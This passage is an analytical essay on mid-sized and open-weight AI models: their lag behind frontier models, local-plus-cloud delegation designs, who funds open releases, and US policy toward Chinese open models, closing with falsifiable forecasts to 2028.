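| Bans on open models will fail, because another country will train and release them | Untested: Washington debated a ban and declined to impose one |

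Lambert also thinks the gap between open and closed models is more likely to grow than shrink, because developers now gain less from copying a model's answers. They need the practice environments in which closed models learn, and companies can keep those secret. The general indexes don't show a growing gap so far. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the frontier when it came out in November, and Cloutier and colleagues think each new generation of open models catches up faster. Kimi's lead on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is weaker evidence against Lambert's view, since Lambert expected open models to stay close in coding.

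Lambert (2026) argues in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that measuring the gap between open and closed models with a single number hides which abilities the open models have. That seems right for mid-sized models, which write decent code but fail nearly every research workflow on Terminal-Bench-Science.

### What a fixed lag means for the share of work

Suppose mid-sized models stay the same number of months behind. At the frontier, METR's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. The horizon of a mid-sized model, as a fraction of the frontier's, is then

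2^(−lag ÷ 3.6).

If mid-sized models lag the frontier by six months, they can handle tasks 31% as long as frontier models can. With a 12-month lag, the figure is 10%. These percentages stay the same as long as the lag and the doubling time do, even though the length of task that mid-sized models can handle also doubles every 3.6 months.

How much work the mid-sized model can do depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose, for example, that the frontier horizon is 24 hours and that people's tasks range from one minute to 24 hours, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so tasks of one to two minutes are as common as tasks of one to two hours. Assume that a model completes every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer.

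| Lag | Mid-sized model's horizon | Share of tasks it can do | Share of working hours in those tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7.6 hours | 84% | 31% |
| 9 months | 4.2 hours | 76% | 18% |
| 12 months | 2.4 hours | 68% | 10% |

In all three cases, the mid-sized model can do most of the tasks, but these make up less than a third of the work, measured by the time people would need to do it. The model would therefore be dominant by number of requests but not by the value of the labour.

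The disagreement between Raffel and Goedecke then depends on whether the mix of tasks stays fixed. If it does, and the lag is six months, the mid-sized model's horizon will pass 24 hours in six months, and it will be able to do everything in the table. If people keep inventing longer tasks as the frontier advances, the share of working hours stays near 10–31% indefinitely. Probably some tasks will stay the same and others will get longer. People won't need ever longer answers about dinner, but a software company may well move from asking for functions to asking for whole products.

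The calculation also assumes that the lag on a general index applies to long software tasks. The newer benchmarks suggest that mid-sized models are further behind on those, so the true figure may be closer to 10% than to 31%. METR's tasks also don't represent all work, and a home computer may run out of memory or take too long on tasks that the model could otherwise complete. Slower progress at the frontier, however, would help mid-sized models. If the horizon doubled every 5.5 months, as Mozilla estimated earlier, the range would be 22% to 47%.

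### A local model that delegates

Local and cloud models may fill different roles. Goedecke describes a design in which a small, fast model responds to the user and passes hard problems to a large, slow one. Thinking Machines and OpenAI already build voice assistants this way, because people notice even a short delay in conversation. Goedecke would not be surprised if, in five years, most AI use went through a model running on a phone or laptop, with data centres still doing almost all the computing.

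Under that arrangement, the local model could take part in every conversation but process almost none of the tokens. Suppose it reads and writes 2,500 tokens while talking to the user, then hands over a job that takes a cloud agent 20 steps. Artificial Analysis measured 27,000 tokens per step for coding agents. At that rate, the cloud model would process 540,000 tokens, and the local model's share of the total would be under 0.5%.

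Belcak and colleagues propose that small models do most of the steps, with a large model helping only where general reasoning is necessary. Lambert proposes nearly the opposite, with a closed frontier model directing the work and calling small open models as tools, for example to read private files on the user's machine and return a summary. The two designs could use the same models but divide tokens and spending between them very differently.

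Which one spreads will depend partly on whether a small model can detect when a problem needs a larger model. Routers are still poor at this, and a front end that fails to delegate a hard problem will give the user a bad answer. In Han and colleagues' trial, a local model that could consult the cloud did better than a local model alone, but worse than the cloud model by itself.

A front end also needn't be mid-sized. For conversation on a phone, speed and battery life matter more than the ability to solve hard problems, which favours models well below 15 billion parameters. A 27-billion-parameter model makes more sense on a workstation, where it could do a good share of the work before delegating.

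### Who will pay for mid-sized models?

All of these forecasts depend on companies continuing to train good models and give them away. Lambert thinks few have a financial reason to do so. If a company sells access to a model, publishing the weights gives competitors the same product. He names Nvidia as the one clear exception, because people who build on open models buy more of its chips.

Alibaba has recently become more selective about which models it releases openly. In August 2026, it announced that it would publish both Qwen3.8-27B and its 2.4-trillion-parameter flagship, Qwen3.8-Max (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*). Three months later, it released its next flagship, Qwen4-Max, without open weights (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Qwen4-Max has the same number of parameters as Qwen3.8-Max and is available only through Alibaba's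 own services, at $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens. On December 4, Alibaba openly released a smaller model, Qwen4 35B A3B.

Two generations are too few to establish a policy, and Alibaba could still release the weights of Qwen4-Max. But selling the largest model and giving away a mid-sized one is a sensible strategy. Free models attract developers to Qwen, some of whom will later pay for Qwen4-Max. Alibaba also gives up little revenue on a mid-sized model, since any company can host one and competition keeps the price low. If other developers adopt this strategy, they will keep releasing mid-sized models, but the best open models will fall further behind the frontier.

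Mid-sized models also have a wider range of sponsors. Google, Nvidia, OpenAI, Mistral, LG and Thinking Machines have all released one since the start of 2025, in some cases to support a business that has little to do with selling tokens. Training one costs far less than training a model like Kimi K3. But many are distilled from larger models, which would be a problem if new large open models stopped appearing. A company with its own closed flagship could still distil from that, but an independent developer would have to rely on ageing open models or on closed ones whose owners forbid distillation.

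Chinese developers, who make most of the leading open models, depend on outside money. The House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) say that these companies sustain heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. The committees want to reduce American use of Chinese models, so they have reason to stress this. But Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* also says that the companies' business models may not last and that continued government support is not guaranteed. The committees add that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models, though any limits would probably affect mid-sized models last.

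Raffel worries that rising costs will make companies less willing to release open models, and wants governments to fund them as a public good. Lambert expects new kinds of funding as countries and companies become uneasy about depending on a few suppliers. Mid-sized models have modest costs by industry standards, so a single government or a group of large companies could afford to keep one reasonably up to date.

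### American policy

The US government has mostly been trying to weaken Chinese open models and encourage American ones. In August it presented companies with a voluntary safety review of new models that exempts open ones, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that the review covers only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, and that open models could lose their exemption if their abilities improve sharply.

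That condition may soon matter. The House committees cite a September finding by an American developer that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous to release widely. Mid-sized models are further behind the frontier, so any rule based on ability would affect them later.

Support for American open models has so far been mostly verbal. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) noted in August that the White House had left open-weight AI off its list of 15 critical technologies. *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026) describes a bill in Congress that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. In November, the House committees recommended building an American alternative,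 and The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reported that two senior House Republicans had asked the president to back low-cost American models.

Measures against Chinese developers have gone further. As of October, the government had neither banned their models nor blacklisted companies for distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). It had relied on limits on government purchases, while Anthropic made its own models harder to copy. In November, the Commerce Department tightened the rules on selling AI chips to data centres abroad (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* presents the chip rules and efforts to prevent distillation as a serious threat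 to Chinese developers.

Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, was due in November but may not arrive until 2027, and Moonshot's releases could also slow, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026). If a developer releases a flagship every 12 months instead of every six, its average lag behind the frontier grows by three months, even if each model is as close to the frontier at release as the last.

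The chip rules should hinder the training of giant models most, because it takes the most computing. Chinese developers could respond by concentrating on mid-sized models, but they would have weaker teacher models and less computing for reinforcement learning. If they fell behind, American companies could fill much of the gap in this size range, but no American open model has come close to Kimi K3.1 Pro at the top.

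### What would count against each forecast by the end of 2028

| Forecast | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
| tombedor.dev: local models may come to dominate | Mid-sized models are within six months of the frontier, but people still send most of their requests to data centres |
| Raffel: local models will be good enough for most tasks | People with a capable model built into their computer still pay for a cloud model to do ordinary tasks |
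| Belcak and colleagues: small models will do most of an agent's steps | Most companies that run agents at scale still use one large model for nearly every step |
| Pateder: Fable 5's level in 16 GB by early 2029 | The best model that fits in 16 GB is still more than 10 points below Fable 5 on the tests of June 2026 |
| Goedecke: people will use the strongest model they can afford | Most spending goes to models that are a year or more behind the frontier, or most requests never leave the user's device |
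| Lambert: open models will stay in perpetual catch-up | An open model leads several broad indexes, including tests with private questions, for three months or more |
| Mixed outcome: a local model talks and the cloud does the hard work | Phone and laptop assistants still send nearly every request straight to a data centre |

Lambert's bet on American developers would fail if their share of open-model use were no higher at the end of 2028 than at the start of 2027.

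Some of these observations need data that nobody publishes today. Only companies such as Apple and Microsoft could count how many requests stay on people's devices, and only the companies that run agents know which model handles each step. To check Pateder's forecast, someone would have to run the June 2026 tests on 2028 models, after developers have had two more years to train on similar questions.
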